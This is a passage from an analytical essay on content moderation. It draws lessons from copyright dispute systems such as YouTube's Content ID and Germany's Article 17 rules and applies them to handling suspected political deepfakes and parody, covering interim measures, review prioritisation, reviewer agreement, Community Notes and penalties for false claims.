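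Uploaders have several reasons to accept a wrong claim. Someone who earns nothing from a video loses little when a record label collects the revenue. Contesting a removal means sending a formal notice that YouTube must share with the claimant, which can reveal personal information, whereas the penalty expires after 90 days if the uploader completes a short course (YouTube's *Submit a copyright counter notification*). Some creators complain in public videos, a practice that *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* examines, and those complaints don't appear in the dispute count.

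Uploaders are probably also more likely to contest a decision when more is at stake. They contested 9.9% of the removals that rights holders requested through YouTube's public web form, about 19 times the rate for Content ID claims. Part of that gap may reflect worse requests, since YouTube judged more than 6% of the web form requests to be likely false claims of ownership.

Wolters Kluwer's *Article 17*, a 2024 blog post, argues that wrongful blocking is real but marginal. Uploaders filed 94,343 fast-track appeals against blocking in the second half of 2023, and roughly 55% succeeded. The post assumes those successes were errors and divides them by all 1.02 billion claims to get a false positive rate of 0.005%. But over 90% of those claims didn't block anything. Dividing by the remaining claims, at most 102 million, gives a rate of at least 0.05%, ten times higher. The post may be right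 that blocking errors are uncommon, but appeals can't establish this because they leave out wrongly blocked uploaders who never appealed.

The same caution applies to moderation in general. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* records 165 million internal appeals to platforms over two years, 30% of which led to a reversal. Appeals evidently correct a lot of mistakes, but nobody can infer from these figures how many remain.

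A better estimate has to include decisions that nobody contested. In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert tested Content ID by privately uploading several thousand videos. An operator can do something similar for parody by asking reviewers to check a random sample of its undisputed removals. If they found 40 permitted parodies among 1,000 removals, about 4% of undisputed removals would be false, give or take 1.2 percentage points, assuming the reviewers were right.

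### What carries over to deception

The Court's approach to clear cases works well here too. Software can recognise a copy of the Harris video, just as it can recognise a song, but someone still has to assess what the poster is doing with it. Germany's flag is also worth copying because the platform asks for it before blocking the upload. This lets the user explain the upload and gives the platform a dated statement to compare with what the user says elsewhere.

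But the legal test for copyright is easier to apply. On 14 April 2026, the Court of Justice held that whether a work is a pastiche depends on an objective assessment, not on its maker's intent. It is enough that someone who knows the original would recognise the pastiche, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *CJEU*. A reviewer could often decide this by comparing two files, and the decision would be the same for every exact copy. A rule against deception has to protect people who don't know the original, and whether a copy breaks that rule can depend on its caption.

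The people harmed are also different. A record label knows which songs it owns and has staff to look for them, whereas voters who believe a fake don't know they have anything to complain about. The politician in the clip does know, but may be just as eager to have an honest parody removed.

The biggest difference is that money can repair most copyright losses. A platform can hold a video's advertising revenue during a dispute and pay it to the winner, and in Germany authors are paid for uses presumed to be permitted while the upload is online. No later payment can undo a vote cast because of a forged recording. Musk's post drew almost all of its views within three days, so a correct decision within Germany's one-week deadline could still have made almost no difference.

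### What happens during the review

Suppose half of a clip's remaining views arrive every 12 hours. A reviewer who removes the clip after three hours prevents 84% of its views, while one who removes it after a day prevents 25%, and one who removes it after a week prevents less than 0.01%.

Delay hurts satirists in the same way. If a platform hides an honest parody for a day and interest fades at the same rate, the parody loses three-quarters of its audience even if the satirist wins the review. Poland made this point about lawful uploads in general. What the platform does with a post during review can therefore matter more than the reviewer's decision.

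| During the review | If the post is honest parody | If the post is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it up unchanged | It loses nothing | It keeps spreading and fooling people |
| Leave it up with a visible notice | The joke may suffer | It keeps spreading but fools fewer people |
| Leave it up but stop recommending it | It loses part of its audience | It spreads more slowly |
| Take it down | It loses most of its audience | It stops spreading on that platform |

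Leaving a post up with a notice is usually the best default, because a mistake in either direction then does less harm. Taking it down first is easier to justify for a fake that gives voters the wrong election date, where the harm would be severe and few satirists would lose anything. Germany makes a similar exception for live sport because a later decision would also be nearly worthless there.

A platform that adopts a German-style flag for suspected deception should display the uploader's parody claim as a satire label on the post. In a copyright dispute, the flag informs only the platform and the rights holder. If a private flag were enough to keep suspected deception online, a forger could claim parody without viewers knowing. Musk could have accepted a public label with one tap and kept his video up, but a forger who accepted one would have undermined the deception.

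Some honest users couldn't accept the parody label. A journalist with a genuine leaked recording shouldn't have to call it parody to keep it online, so the platform would also need to let uploaders say a recording is real, and then quickly check the file. A deadpan satirist who refuses the label would also have to wait for a reviewer.

### Which posts people should review

Platforms often send human reviewers the posts that a classifier is least sure about, which wastes their time on posts that hardly anyone will see. Suppose one clip has a 50% chance of being deceptive and will get 1,000 more views, while a second has a 20% chance and will get 500,000. The expected number of views of deceptive content is 500 for the first clip and 100,000 for the second. Reviewers should see the second clip first, while most of those views are still to come.

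Reviewers would see popular parodies sooner under this system, but the parodies would stay up while awaiting review. The platform could also skip review for posts that already carry a prominent parody label, unless the clip could cause serious harm despite the label.

An operator also has to decide what reviewers see. For a suspected fake of a politician, the most useful items are probably these:

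- the post as it appears on a phone, with the caption cut off where the app cuts it off
- the earliest copy the platform can find, with its original caption
- the work that the clip imitates, if someone has identified it
- the account's recent posts and the uploader's explanation
- the rule that the platform thinks the post breaks

Sending the uploader the same statement of the rule would prevent a repeat of the "two buttons" case, in which the user argued against a reason Facebook had dropped. Reviewers should judge what the poster meant separately from what viewers will believe, since most viewers never see the account's history.

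### How often reviewers agree

No platform appears to publish how often its reviewers agree about satire, and the available research measures this only indirectly. Two of Fakeddit's creators agreed only moderately when they labeled 150 Reddit posts, but many of those posts weren't satire. In Zhang, Peng and Loftin's test of three moderation rules, pairs of annotators agreed 71% of the time about whether an author had harmful intentions. Judging intent is closer to what a parody reviewer does.

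That figure allows a rough estimate of the benefit of asking more people. If each reviewer is right with probability r and their errors are independent, two reviewers agree with probability

r² + (1 − r)².

Agreement of 71% then implies that each reviewer is right about 82% of the time, and a majority of three would be right about 92% of the time. If the platform calls in a third reviewer only when the first two disagree, it gets the same result with an average of 2.29 reviews per post instead of three.

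In practice, reviewers' errors aren't independent, as the "two buttons" case showed, so the third reviewer should be someone who knows the language, the political dispute or the format of the joke.

Disagreement among reviewers can also be useful. If three informed reviewers can't agree on whether viewers will recognise a clip as parody, some viewers probably won't. That is a reason to put a notice on the post, but removing the post would require more confidence about the poster's intent.

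### Notes written by users

Crowd-written notes let a platform consult far more people. On X, any user can volunteer for Community Notes, but contributors must earn a high enough score before writing notes, according to *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025). X displays a note only if enough people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

No published study appears to have measured how well such notes work under satirical posts, but research on other posts is somewhat encouraging. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites one finding that a small, politically balanced group can judge disputed political stories as well as professional fact-checkers. It cites another that the odds of raters finding a note helpful are 2.33 times higher if the note links to an outside source. A note under a copied Babylon Bee article can link to the original, which shows where the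 story came from without accusing the person who shared it of lying.

Crowds have a harder time judging whether a joke is obvious. A candidate's supporters may want a note on a fake advertisement, while opponents insist that everybody gets the joke. Contributors disagreed about whether Musk's post needed a note. If contributors split along party lines, the note will not appear, even when thousands of viewers are confused, because opposing groups must agree on it.

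*Two Fault Lines* also describes a simulation in which X's system suppressed a substantial share of helpful notes and small coordinated groups could influence which notes appeared. A platform could reasonably use crowds to find a clip's source and alert reviewers, but a missing note is poor evidence that viewers understand the joke.

### Penalties for false claims

Germany's act penalises abuse by users, rights holders and platforms. Users who repeatedly flag uploads wrongly temporarily lose the ability to flag them, and rights holders who repeatedly make unjustified demands for immediate blocking lose the ability to make such demands. Anyone who carelessly or deliberately claims another person's work must pay for the damage, and a users' association can sue a platform that repeatedly blocks lawful uploads. YouTube has a narrower rule. According to its *Learn about Content ID claims*, copyright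 owners who repeatedly mark the wrong part of a video can lose access to the manual claiming tool.

Penalties for repeated abuse do little to stop a forger who needs only one successful post and can then abandon the account. They can also penalize honest satirists. Suppose a satirist flags 20 genuine parodies in a year and reviewers judge each one correctly 85% of the time. The satirist has about a 60% chance of losing at least three reviews, so a rule that withdrew the flag after three losses would probably penalize someone who never made a false claim.

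Losing a review should therefore not count by itself as making a false claim. The operator should look for evidence of dishonesty, such as a user who flagged a clip as parody and told followers elsewhere that it was a leak. The same standard should apply to people who report posts. A campaign that organises hundreds of complaints about an obvious joke should lose its priority in the queue, but a viewer who was honestly confused has given the platform useful evidence.
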